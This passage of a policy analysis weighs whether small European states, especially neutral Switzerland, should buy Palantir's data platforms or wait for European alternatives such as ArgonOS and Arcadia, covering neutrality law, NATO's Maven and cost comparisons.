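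Palantir's Zurich office raises the separate question of whether a neutral country should let engineers on its territory work on software for foreign armies. Swissinfo's *Why Palantir is becoming a risky bet for Switzerland* reports that about 60 people at the office develop and sell the company's products. Two managers told the journalists that the staff work on Foundry, not Gotham, and that the office does no business directly related to Israel, but they admitted that armies can also use Foundry. Republik (2025) lists Israel and Ukraine among the countries where Palantir's products are in use.

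Swiss officials wanted Palantir to open an office in Switzerland. In 2016 the national investment-promotion organisation recorded what the company wanted in a European site, including tax incentives and simpler work permits. It also organised the finance minister's visit to the company's headquarters in 2018. This policy is consistent with the army's objections, since an office that develops software has no access to Swiss army data. To a country at war, however, the office may matter more than a Swiss purchase would, because its enemy can end up using the software developed there.

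Switzerland regulates private security services abroad under the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über die im Ausland erbrachten privaten Sicherheitsdienstleistungen* (2013), which journalists call the "mercenary law". One of its four stated purposes is to preserve Swiss neutrality. It covers services including guarding, intelligence work, maintenance, training, and operational or logistical support for armed forces. Before the law took effect in 2015, large international security companies had considered opening Swiss branches because no law covered their business, according to EFK, the federal audit office.

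A company that plans such a service must first report it to the foreign ministry. The *Federal Act of 27 September 2013 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013), an English translation of the same law, requires the company to describe the activity, where it will take place, who will do the work and who the client is. The ministry can then open a review and ban the activity if the economic affairs secretariat (SECO) and the defence ministry agree. Under the *Ordinance of 24 June 2015 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2015), the case goes to the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, if the three bodies cannot agree or if the case is of considerable importance to foreign or security policy.

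Officials have applied the law to technical support before. In 2019 the foreign ministry (EDA) banned the aircraft maker Pilatus from supporting the Saudi and Emirati armed forces. Pilatus had managed spare parts and repaired faults in training aircraft for them. It challenged the ban in court. The government then revised the ordinance from 2021 and exempted some services closely connected with an export, according to the EDA's guide for companies.

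Fichter, Meyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Warum Palantir zum Risiko für die Schweiz wird* that setting up and maintaining IT infrastructure counts as logistical support under the law. A Zurich engineer who kept a foreign army's Foundry system running would then be doing much the same job as the Pilatus mechanics. The law would be harder to apply to an engineer who improved a charting tool that Palantir sends to all its customers, from drug companies to armies. The managers' description of the Zurich work suggests the second kind of job, but outsiders cannot check it.

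In December 2025 the Swiss foreign ministry was examining whether Palantir had to report its activities. It does not appear to have announced a decision. If it decided that the reporting duty applies, Palantir would have to declare its work and get approval from a Swiss authority.

A similar inquiry about Google suggests the likely result. Swissinfo's *Google's business dealings with Israel* (2026) reports that neither the law on security services nor Swiss arms-control law covers Google's cloud work for the Israeli government. The work is part of Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract Israel signed with Google and Amazon. Google says it provides only general, standardised cloud services. Palantir could say the same about Foundry's basic code, but less easily about the work its engineers do for individual customers.

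Switzerland also has no specific export controls for new technologies such as AI, although Fichter and colleagues describe Palantir's products as dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. Palantir and SECO both say that export controls do not apply to the company's work in Zurich. Farah Rumy, a Social Democrat member of parliament, wants stricter rules. Reto Nause of the Centre Party replies that Switzerland would lose its appeal as a technology hub "if developers were suddenly labelled as mercenaries". SECO acknowledges that controls have lagged behind the military use of modern tools, but the government sees no urgent need to act.

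The 1907 convention does not oblige Switzerland to close the gap, because a neutral state need not prevent private exports. If Switzerland did impose a ban, however, it would have to apply it to both sides in a war. The Swiss government followed this rule in 2022, when it refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine. An equal ban on software support would hurt Ukraine, which uses Palantir's products, but not Russia, because Palantir does not sell to Russia.

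### The Swiss vote of September 2026

On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters voted on a proposal to tighten their country's neutrality. It would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution, according to the Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*. It would have banned cooperation with any military alliance unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. It would also have banned sanctions on states at war, apart from UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions.

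New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026) reports that 70.1 per cent voted against the initiative, and Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports that every canton rejected it. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said this was "not a vote against neutrality". He said Switzerland could continue to decide on sanctions case by case and to work with partners where this improved its security.

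The proposal would still have allowed the army to buy American software, but it would probably have prevented the army from connecting that software to NATO's systems in peacetime. The government can now decide for itself whether to make that connection. The vote is poor evidence of what the Swiss think about Palantir, because the campaign grew out of anger at Switzerland's sanctions on Russia.

### Neutral inside the European Union

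Austria and Ireland are neutral but belong to the EU. Austria declared permanent neutrality in a constitutional law of October 1955, which rules out military alliances and foreign bases. Shortly before joining the EU in January 1995, it amended its constitution to allow it to take part in the Union's common foreign policy, including sanctions. Irish neutrality is mostly government policy, although the constitution keeps the country out of a common EU defence. The EU treaty requires members to help one another against an armed attack, but it also requires respect for some members' particular defence policies, which is generally understood to protect the neutrals.

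Austria and Ireland have less to lose from an American software contract than a neutral state outside every bloc, because Russia already regards them as members of the EU, which sanctions it and finances Ukraine's defence, even though neither country sends Ukraine weapons. They can also ask the EU to speak for them if the US government interrupts a service, which Switzerland cannot do. A French or German product might suit them better politically, but France and Germany are NATO members, so the Russian military would hardly consider either government impartial.

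Ireland has helped one belligerent much more visibly than by buying its software. For years, aircraft carrying American troops have refuelled at Shannon Airport, including on the way to the Iraq war. In 2003 an Irish High Court judge found that allowing a belligerent to move large numbers of troops through neutral territory violated the customary law of neutrality, but that a citizen could not enforce this rule in an Irish court. The flights continued, and Ireland suffered no serious consequences. However, Iraq had no means of striking Ireland, so this offers only limited reassurance to a neutral state close to a war.

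### Have neutrals always bought foreign weapons?

Neutral states have long bought fighter aircraft and missiles abroad, so buying from a foreign power does not by itself rule out neutrality. Switzerland bought Messerschmitt fighters from Germany shortly before the Second World War, and in 1940 Swiss pilots used them to shoot down several German aircraft that had entered Swiss airspace. It later bought French Mirages, British Bloodhound missiles and American F/A-18s, and in 2022 it ordered 36 American F-35s. Austria flies the Eurofighter, which four NATO countries build together.

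Neutral states have also depended on suppliers at war before. In 1944 a German night fighter with secret radar equipment landed near Zurich. The Swiss destroyed the plane in return for being allowed to buy twelve newer Messerschmitts from Germany. In July 2025 the United States told Switzerland that its Patriot air-defence missiles would arrive late because Ukraine had priority. Switzerland had chosen its supplier carefully, but a war in which it was neutral still delayed the delivery.

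A data platform differs from these weapons mainly in the information it holds. An older fighter contains little information about the country that flies it, whereas a command platform may hold the position of every unit, the state of its supplies and the plans for defending the border. A platform is also harder for other countries to monitor. They can see on radar whether a Swiss jet is escorting a belligerent's bombers, but they cannot see whether a Swiss server is sending out tracking data. Platforms also usually change faster, since a vendor may update them every few weeks.

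The F-35 has narrowed this difference. It needs American software updates and regularly revised data files to recognise threats, and it sends maintenance data to a support system run from the United States. A government that flies it has a weak case for rejecting a software platform just because an American company made it. It can still object that the platform would hold far more of the country's secrets, which is close to the Swiss army's complaint about control of data.

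Police software usually matters less to neutrality. A file on a smuggler's van would not help a belligerent plan an air strike, and the convention does not count a neutral citizen's work in "police or civil administration" as support for a belligerent. Counter-espionage records are an exception. If the neutral's police or intelligence service were watching agents of both sides and one side could read the files, that side would learn which of its own agents to withdraw and which of the enemy's to follow.

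## What does a small state lose by refusing the leading product?

A small state that refuses the leading product mostly loses time. If it turns Palantir down, it may have to work for several years with older or less complete software until a replacement is ready. How much this delay matters depends on how likely the state is to need the system in those years, and on how much better the leading product is. Supporters of buying have a strong case on the first point, but the public evidence on the second is weaker than the figures they usually quote suggest.

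### Why NATO bought Maven

NATO finalised its purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NCIA, the NATO agency that bought the system, said in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement and was one of the fastest in NATO's history. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

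The American version is the best documented. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how an officer uses it. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The officer reviews the box and selects the target, and the software compares nearby aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into its installation.

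By March 2026 NATO had installed its version of Palantir's Maven Smart System at SHAPE and at its joint force command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, with the command in Norfolk, Virginia, due to follow, according to Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end*. On 22 June the system reached "full technical operational capability", and NATO's security board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) adds that it can run language models from different companies, including France's Mistral. That is a useful precaution, because the Pentagon's version relied on Anthropic's Claude alone when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out this year, and officials found Claude hard to replace.

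In May 2026 Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French head of NATO's modernisation command, Allied Command Transformation, defended the choice by saying that no rival could deliver a comparable system fast enough. His command's *Building Operational Advantage* (2026) makes the same point about military technology in general, describing the challenge as turning innovation into usable, compatible equipment in time. France has pushed hardest for European autonomy, so national loyalty does not explain Vandier's view. But he was defending a purchase NATO had already made, and six months is a short time to test several rivals.

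### What happens when an ally's data does not fit

Interoperability is the ability of different forces' systems to exchange and use information. Suppose a small ally's drone spots ten tanks near a bridge, but the army's software stores the sighting in a format that NATO's system cannot read. An officer has to phone it in, and someone at headquarters has to type it up. If this takes 15 minutes and the tanks are driving at 30 kilometres an hour, they will have moved 7.5 kilometres by the time they appear on NATO's map.

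An ally can avoid the worst of this by using NATO's standard message formats. It can then report positions automatically, receive orders and show allied units on its own map. Richer information is harder to translate, so headquarters might see a symbol for the tanks but be unable to open the drone video behind it or connect it with last week's sighting of the same unit. The ally's artillery might be missing from the list of weapons that could hit the bridge. The ally would also struggle to use the programs that others build inside Maven. NATO built more than 50 in 2025, according to the officer in charge of the project, quoted by Janes.

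This is a good argument for compatible software, but an ally can have that without buying Maven. NATO describes Maven as a platform that connects existing command systems. The Danish company Systematic points out that NATO has chosen its SitaWare product for commanding land forces. Systematic has an interest in saying that armies should add AI to the software they already use, but NATO's choice shows that it works with more than one vendor.

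Buying the same software as the United States does not give an ally the right to see everything in it. CSIS describes a Maven function that tracks American disclosure rules and sends partners only the material those rules allow. A Lithuanian officer using Maven would still depend on an American decision about what to share.

Connecting different platforms takes ongoing work because somebody has to update the translation between them whenever a vendor changes its format. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, still considers smooth exchange between platforms an open question, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. A small army with few programmers may reasonably prefer to pay a vendor to make the connections work.

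### Ukraine, American weapons and Karp's warnings

Palantir's supporters also point to Ukraine, whose forces have used Maven widely against Russia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, which carries the same Reuters report. Louis Mosley, Palantir's European head, mainly argues to Germany that the company has proved its software in combat. He also signed an agreement with Ukraine's economy ministry in March 2024, according to a photograph in *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash* (Mukhina, 2026).

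Ukraine's experience is good evidence that the software works in combat, where radios are jammed and the enemy adapts. It is weaker evidence that Ukraine would have done worse with another product, because its forces also rely on Delta, a command system developed in Ukraine, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to any success.

Another argument is that refusing American software protects little independence, because European forces already depend on the United States for much more. *EU defense remains heavily reliant on the United States* (Noll, 2026) lists Patriot air-defence missiles, Tomahawk cruise missiles, F-35 fighters and Starlink satellite internet. Europe also lacks a self-sufficient network of satellites, sensors and command posts to find targets for its missiles. If Washington withdrew all of this at once, losing a data platform as well would make little difference.

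But, as with Lithuania, the United States could withdraw the software alone. Dependence on software may also be one of the quicker kinds to end. The Dutch defence ministry expects a basic replacement for Palantir by mid-2028, while Noll reports that Europeans do not expect real independence in long-range strikes until the 2030s. The argument is more convincing as a point about priorities, because a small state with money for only one replacement might get more security from European air-defence missiles than from European software.

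Palantir's Alex Karp argues more aggressively for buying. In Warsaw on 27 November 2026, the day Poland signed a contract for Maven, he called the Europeans responsible for innovation "half-idiots or cowards", according to the French-language *Demi idiots* (Belfiore, 2026). *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that he also described Europe's technological position as deeply concerning. The insults add nothing to his argument, but his underlying warning that governments may trade a working system for one that does not yet exist should be answered with evidence.

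### How much better does Maven make an army?

The most quoted result comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The head of an American intelligence agency later said that the small team could "match and even exceed" the old one, according to Breaking Defense (2025). CSIS repeats the figure, but all these accounts are based on the same exercises.

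The figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The study was written to draw lessons from how the corps developed the software with several companies. It compares an exercise with a real war, and a team from the 2020s with one from 2003 that had far fewer drones and slower networks. The comparison therefore supports the claim that modern software saves a great deal of labour, but it doesn't show whether Maven saves more than another modern product.

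Other figures come mainly from people who built or run the system. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, said it let staff plan an operation the size of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people (Hvylya, *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*). This does not contradict the other figure, because planning a whole war is a bigger job than running one targeting team. The Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A team can now go from detecting a target to striking it in minutes instead of hours, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which summarizes journalism based on years of reporting about the project.

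The best-documented operation is this year's American war with Iran. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. That number does not show how many strikes hit the right target, and it also depended on hundreds of aircraft and missiles. A small army with ammunition for 30 long-range strikes gains little from software that can find 1,000 targets, though it would benefit from choosing the best 30.

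Speed can also reduce the time for checking. The developers wanted to help a commander handle 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes a published test that compared the software with human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while the analysts managed 84 per cent. Its success rate fell further outside deserts, the setting for most of its training data. The test is some years old and recognition models have improved greatly since, so these numbers don't show how well the current product performs. An army that expects to fight in snow and forest should still ask for test results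 from those conditions.

Some of the gain from the leading product may have little to do with the vendor. In a 2026 study of ammunition supply and air sortie planning, CSET found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which individual units kept in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets. An army that bought Maven without fixing this would gain less than it expected, and fixing it could make even a lesser product much more useful.

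NATO itself has few results so far. The June milestone means that the system met the alliance's requirements and is allowed to run on its secret network, but it doesn't show that the system improves decisions. In March Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander in Norfolk, told Rozouvan that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO's forces in Europe, is more definite, saying he has found nothing else that can "pull together as much of a diverse set of data" as flexibly. Few people are better placed to judge, but he is a customer and cited no test against a rival product.

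The public evidence is no better for police work, as the Danish police's mixed internal review of POL-INTEL suggests. A force that refuses Palantir loses only the cases that Palantir's software would solve and the next-best product would not. In the smuggling example, any decent link-analysis program could connect the phone number, the man and the van once someone had loaded the three records.

### Comparing the expected losses

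A ministry can combine these arguments by multiplying each possible harm by its likelihood. Let *w* be the chance of war during the period and *D* the extra damage the state would suffer in it from having the weaker system. Let *a* be the chance that a foreign government reads the data and *A* the resulting harm, and let *c* be the chance of a cut-off and *C* the resulting harm. If prices are similar, buying the leading product has the lower expected loss when *wD* is greater than *aA + cC*.

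The table applies this to two imaginary states over ten years. They agree about everything except the risk of war.

| | State next to a hostile power | State far from any threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war (*w*) | 5% | 0.2% |
| Extra damage with the weaker system (*D*) | €20 billion | €20 billion |
| **Expected loss from refusing** | **€1,000 million** | **€40 million** |
| Foreign access (10% chance of €2 billion in harm) | €200 million | €200 million |
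| Cut-off (5% chance of €2 billion in harm) | €100 million | €100 million |
| **Expected loss from buying** | **€300 million** | **€300 million** |

On these invented numbers, the threatened state should buy the leading system and the safe one should refuse it. The threatened state needs to expect the system to save it more than €6 billion in a war to justify buying, while the safe state would need to expect savings of more than €150 billion.

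The result changes if a rival is available, because *D* measures the gap between the leading product and the next best. Germany's shortlisted alternatives should provide about 80 per cent of what its forces need within a year, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. If such a system also prevented 80 per cent of the extra damage, *D* would fall to €4 billion, and refusing would cost the threatened state €200 million, which is less than buying would cost. Meeting 80 per cent of the requirements might, however, prevent more or less than 80 per cent of the damage.

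If the rival takes two years to arrive and the risk of war is the same every year, the state has a 1 per cent chance of losing €20 billion during those two years, an expected loss of €200 million. Over the other eight years it has a 4 per cent chance of losing €4 billion, which adds €160 million. The expected cost of waiting is therefore €360 million, and buying is better again. Most of the loss comes from the first two years, so Vandier's argument about speed is stronger than any claim about quality.

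Buying the leading product temporarily can cost less than either option. If the risks of buying are also spread evenly over time, two years of use carries €60 million in expected harm, and the later years add €160 million, for a total of €220 million. This is the best choice as long as leaving the first vendor costs less than €80 million. The Dutch defence ministry's plan to keep Palantir until a European system works follows the same logic and has the same weakness, since the saving disappears if the replacement is late or the switching cost is high.

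The calculation treats war and a cut-off as separate events, which overstates the value of the foreign product. If the vendor's government withdraws the system in a crisis, the buyer cannot use it in the war that follows. If the threatened state put the chance of this at 20 per cent, the benefit of buying shown in the table would fall from €1,000 million to €800 million. Palantir told Reuters that nobody can switch off NATO's Maven remotely from the United States, but an installed system can still stop receiving updates and American data.

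### Why Poland and Switzerland can both be right

Poland, a larger state that borders Ukraine, Belarus and Kaliningrad, will pay about $300 million over five years for Maven. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, called the contract a "watershed moment" for the armed forces, according to The News International's *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years* (2026). Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026) reports that the ministry wants the software for command, logistics, cyberdefence, training and reconnaissance.

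Kosiniak-Kamysz also said that the encryption keys, servers and information would belong only to the Polish forces, according to InternetUA's *Оборонні системи зі ШІ* (2026). If the contract works that way, Poland can use the system with less risk of foreign access. Lithuania, which is still deciding, faces much the same threat with a far smaller army and has even less time to wait for a European product.

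Switzerland's position is nearly the opposite. It borders no hostile state, expects no NATO help that would depend on shared software, and wants to protect its neutrality. Its army's reviewers found Palantir's performance impressive, but the army could still reasonably conclude that the benefit was too small to justify the risk. Denmark is harder to place because it faces both a Russian threat in the Baltic and American pressure over Greenland. The opposition parties that want Palantir reconsidered and the government that excluded it weigh these dangers differently.

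A state that refuses the leading product now can buy it later, but probably not at the last moment. NATO took six months to buy Maven and nearly 15 more to bring it to full technical capability, with Palantir's engineers and many NATO specialists working on it. At that pace, a small state would need about 21 months' warning of a war to have the system fully working in time.

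## Do European or home-built systems remove the dependence?

European and home-built systems reduce the dependence but do not remove it. A state that buys a French platform no longer needs an American company to maintain the system, but it still depends on a foreign vendor, and the platform still runs on chips designed in the United States. Building at home removes more of the dependence, but few small states could justify the cost per user. The language model is the exception, because a small state can now run a good one without anyone's permission.

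### ArgonOS, the French rival to Gotham

ChapsVision, the French company replacing Palantir at France's domestic intelligence service, sells ArgonOS, the European product closest to Gotham. The platform takes in documents, images, video, sound and web material, picks out names and places, and links them in an ontology. *ArgonOS Data & AI Platform for critical business decisions*, published by ChapsVision, advertises more than 200 ready-made connectors and support for over 60 languages. Customers can install it in a private cloud, on their own machines or on an air-gapped network. If all this is accurate, the analyst in the smuggling case could do much the same work with ArgonOS as with Gotham.

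Silvano Sansoni, the managing director of ChapsVision, dislikes the label "European Palantir". He said in Tech.eu's *“We are a very different company to Palantir,” says “discreet” French replacement* (2026) that the comparison was good for advertising but that his company had different values. ChapsVision is also much smaller, with revenue of €157 million in 2024 against $2.9 billion for Palantir, according to Le Grand Continent's *Qu’est-ce que ChapsVision, l’entreprise française retenue par Paris pour remplacer Palantir ?* (2026).

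It has also grown by buying 29 other firms, according to *Palantir faces growing continental backlash*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. Its machine translation, company search engine and lawful interception tools all came from those firms. Parts from different makers can each work well but fit together badly, so a buyer should test the whole platform as well as each function.

German media reported in May that the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, had also chosen ArgonOS, but neither the agency nor ChapsVision would confirm it (DW, *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software*, 2026). *Germany chooses EU analytics company over US-based Palantir* (Biggs, 2026) describes a system that runs locally and uses no cloud, even for its AI functions. That design would rule out a cut-off like the one in June 2026.

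No published trial compares ChapsVision's ArgonOS with Palantir's Gotham. According to Theatrum Belli, ChapsVision says the French authorities chose ArgonOS for its performance, security and compatibility with other systems. ArgonOS also outlasted a joint venture of Thales and Atos, two much larger companies. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Bloomberg that the quality of Palantir's European rivals remains an "open question".

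The price is also uncertain, so a ministry that expects the French product to be cheaper has no reliable figure to support that. A Bloomberg analyst estimated that the French intelligence service's contract alone would be worth at least $100 million, well above the €40 million that Theatrum Belli gives for the whole programme.

A French platform can still depend on American technology. A parliamentary inquiry by the Assemblée nationale found that the French administration depends on Microsoft's operating systems, Oracle's databases and VMware's software, which divides one physical server into several virtual ones. If a ministry installed ArgonOS without changing anything else, the platform would run on several layers of American software. ChapsVision has been reducing its own exposure to American technology. In June it announced that it was entrusting a "strategic share" of its cloud infrastructure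 to Scaleway, a French provider, which will support the development of ArgonOS. It calls the choice "resolutely sovereign" (ChapsVision, 2026).

### Artemis and Arcadia

The French armed forces' project started earlier than ChapsVision's and has had more trouble. France's defence procurement agency, the DGA, launched Artemis in 2017 to give military intelligence a platform comparable to Gotham. In 2019 it handed the work to Athéa, a joint venture of Thales and Atos.

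*Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, a May 2026 newsletter article from The Wald Brief, gives the best public account of what followed. By 2021 a French member of parliament was calling Artemis "unworkable and unsuitable". Several estimates put spending above €120 million by 2024. The ministry considered ending the project, but specialists in military intelligence argued that they had no credible alternative, so the DGA took charge again and kept Thales as the contractor.

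A senior officer who supervised the project told the newsletter that Artemis now "works". An engineer said it could not yet designate targets, but he expected something like a real alternative to Maven by 2027. Artemis now mostly brings data together in one place. Nearly all of these people are unnamed and close to the project, so their admissions about its limits are more believable than their forecasts.

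Another French project failed outright in 2025, when the military ended an effort to build its own system for analysing data across its services and bought SitaWare from the Danish company Systematic. France has one of Europe's largest defence industries, but it became the customer of a company from a small state.

Arcadia, the newer French system, uses AI to combine battlefield data into one picture for commanders. The French government presents it as a direct substitute for Maven. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the French Senate in June 2026 that it would meet NATO standards, according to TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. The French military is testing it and has begun offering it to allies, but has published no test results.

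Arcadia is not yet ready for ordinary use. Alexandre Lahousse, the DGA's deputy head, told Reuters in November that the agency planned to award at least some of the contracts by the end of the year and have a version ready for the field by mid-2027, according to The Jerusalem Post. French officials have therefore been promoting the system abroad before hiring all the companies that will build it.

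France's independence is also weaker in hardware than in software. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, examined Asgard, a French supercomputer for defence AI that started work in September 2025. The French company Orange manages its software and France fully controls its operation, but the American company Hewlett-Packard designed it and Nvidia, also American, supplied the chips. A system like Arcadia needs similar chips whether or not it uses Asgard, and no European company makes an equivalent.

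### What the German military tested

The German military excluded Palantir in April 2026 and then looked for replacements in what may be two separate projects. osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir, Pivots to Domestic and European Tech* repeats a report by the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that the military had shortlisted three companies to supply data-integration software for its planned private cloud. Two were German, Almato of Stuttgart and the Berlin start-up Orcrist, and the third was ChapsVision. The military intended to test their products over the summer and award a contract by the end of the year.

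In September Thomas Daum, the vice-admiral who had refused Palantir, described a much wider search. His staff were reviewing offers from 30 companies for software that analyses battlefield data, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative*. Most of the offers were German, including one from the sensor maker Hensoldt and the AI company Helsing, and ChapsVision was again among the few foreign candidates. Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and a complete system in mid-2028. He declined to estimate the cost, saying only that it should stay realistic.

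By mid-November the military had narrowed its choice to a handful of products, according to Reuters' unnamed source. The military has not published the results of the summer tests or the name of a winner, so a small state cannot yet use the German evaluation to judge the three companies' products.

Choosing the products will be easier than making them work together. TNW's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military* warns that by 2028 the military could have capable tools that do not form a useful system. Palantir has an advantage here because its functions already share one platform. Derk Boswijk, who is responsible for the Dutch replacement, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge but that it is "very fragmented".

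In November, Helsing presented one of the missing pieces, a program called Clarity. It uses AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves, to find targets and assign weapons to them (hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026)). According to InternetUA, the company says it could deliver a first version within months to the German brigade stationed in Lithuania. German troops in Lithuania could then be using Helsing's software while the Lithuanian army used Palantir's, and the two would have to exchange data from the start of a war.

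Loïc Mougeolle, who runs Comand AI, a French maker of battlefield software, acknowledged to Bloomberg that European military software is not yet world-class. He also argued that a country loses a chance to catch up each time it buys from abroad. Both claims are plausible, but a small state that buys a weaker product to help European industry takes on a military risk for a benefit that will mostly go to French and German companies.

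### Would a French system be a new dependence?

German officials warned in internal government notes, which Politico obtained in September, that the French system Arcadia could replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. According to TNW, the officials accepted that Germany would have to share information with Arcadia, but wrote that working with France on it "must not undermine national efforts" to build a German platform.

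They objected mainly to the suppliers. According to the notes, Arcadia's data and technology come only from French companies, and those named are Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. Airbus doesn't fit that description well, because the German state owns about as much of it as the French state does. The other three do, and if one of them supplied the AI models or the software that joins the data, a German commander would depend on that company every day.

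France also failed to get Arcadia recognised as a European project. The European Commission had set aside €3.3 million for it, then concluded that it did not meet the criteria for a "European Defence Project of Common Interest". French officials criticised the decision and tried to keep the money. The Commission has invited a new application once the project is more mature, so it has not judged the software to be poor. The sum was small for a system of this size, but without the status Arcadia remains a French national project that other states may buy.

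In July Friedrich Merz and Emmanuel Macron agreed to explore a shared European network for military data. Their declaration named Arcadia "as well as comparable German solutions", which left the choice open. Earlier that year their countries' joint fighter-jet project with Spain had collapsed after long disputes between the companies involved.

Germany can afford to build its own platform, but a small state will be a foreign customer whether it buys from Palantir, ChapsVision or Helsing. It therefore has to judge which vendor's home government is least likely to misuse the connection, and how much harm that government could do.

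European governments have also cut off customers. In June 1967 France stopped arms deliveries to Israel, whose air force flew French Mirages, and never delivered 50 more jets that Israel had ordered. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, Germany restricted exports of protective equipment, and its customs officers held up a lorry carrying about 240,000 masks to Switzerland. Germany had no dispute with Switzerland but was short of masks, and software engineers could be just as scarce in a European war.

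A French or German supplier still has advantages for most small European states. France makes no claim to Greenland, and it has fewer other ways to apply pressure than the United States. Denmark and Norway already depend on the United States for their F-35 fighters and much of their satellite intelligence, so if they bought a French command system, no single government could interrupt all three at once. EU members could take a dispute with France to shared institutions, but this protection is weaker for security-critical systems because the EU treaties leave national security to each state. Non-members such as Switzerland, Norway and Serbia would have even less recourse.

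A small vendor also has a stronger reason to keep a small customer happy. A contract worth €5 million a year would equal about 3 per cent of ChapsVision's 2024 revenue, but less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue Palantir expects this year. But a company of ChapsVision's size is more likely to fail or be sold. France can block foreign takeovers of firms important to its security, but it would use that power to protect French interests.

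French agencies will probably come first in other ways. The licence for ArgonOS could let more French agencies adopt it at no extra cost, according to The Wald Brief, and Le Grand Continent expects every French ministry to have access from 2028. A Danish or Swiss agency would presumably pay the full price. It could also expect to wait for an urgent fix if the DGSI needed one at the same time.

ChapsVision's arrangement in Germany suggests a way to reduce these problems. ChapsVision develops the platform, while the German company rola Security Solutions writes the connectors, adapts the software for German agencies and trains their staff, and another German firm helps operate it (rola Security Solutions' *rola and ChapsVision Announce Strategic Partnership*). A small state could ask for the same division of labour with a local company. If ChapsVision withdrew, the people who understood the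 ontology and the connectors would still be in the country. They could keep the system running for a while, but they would lack the right and the knowledge to rewrite its core.

Switching to a European vendor does not satisfy people who object to such platforms whoever makes them. Clara Bünger, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, told DW that replacing Palantir with ChapsVision was "false marketing", because the real problem is an intelligence agency automatically merging and searching huge amounts of data. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at a German civil rights organisation, called all such tools "black boxes". rola Security Solutions says ArgonOS is not a black box, by which it means that agencies can see and change how the platform organises their data. Görlitz wants to know how the software reaches its conclusions about people, which may be no easier for a French vendor's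 customer to find out.

### What a home-built platform costs

A state that builds its own platform avoids a foreign vendor, but it has to spread the cost over far fewer users. Suppose a platform costs *F* to develop and stays in use for *T* years, with a yearly upkeep of *M*. If it has *N* users, each one costs

(*F*/*T* + *M*) / *N*

a year. Take a development cost of €100 million over ten years and upkeep of €20 million a year. The platform then costs €30 million a year, which is €6,000 per user for a force with 5,000 users and €300 per user for one with 100,000.

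These figures are illustrative, but the development cost is not pessimistic. France had reportedly spent more than €120 million on Artemis before it could designate targets, and Denmark lost about €76 million on POLSAG, which was only a case-handling system. If development cost €200 million, the small force would pay €8,000 per user.

The Danish police paid Palantir about €280 a year for each user of POL-INTEL's search box. With the same 10,000 users, the home-built platform in the example would cost €3,000 each, more than ten times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Danish figure leaves out the police's own staff, whose work on connectors and databases would count as upkeep in a home-built system. Staff costs would still have to be very large to close the gap.

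If AI coding tools halved the development cost, the small force would pay €5,000 per user instead of €6,000, because two-thirds of the original cost is upkeep. Halving the upkeep instead would bring the figure down to €4,000. But many of the best coding tools are American hosted services, so a state that relied on them to maintain its own platform would bring back part of the dependence.

A small state can lower the cost by writing only the connectors and ontology itself and using an existing open-source database for link analysis. This would probably be enough for the smuggling case, which needed only three links, but it would not be enough to follow thousands of moving objects on a battlefield.

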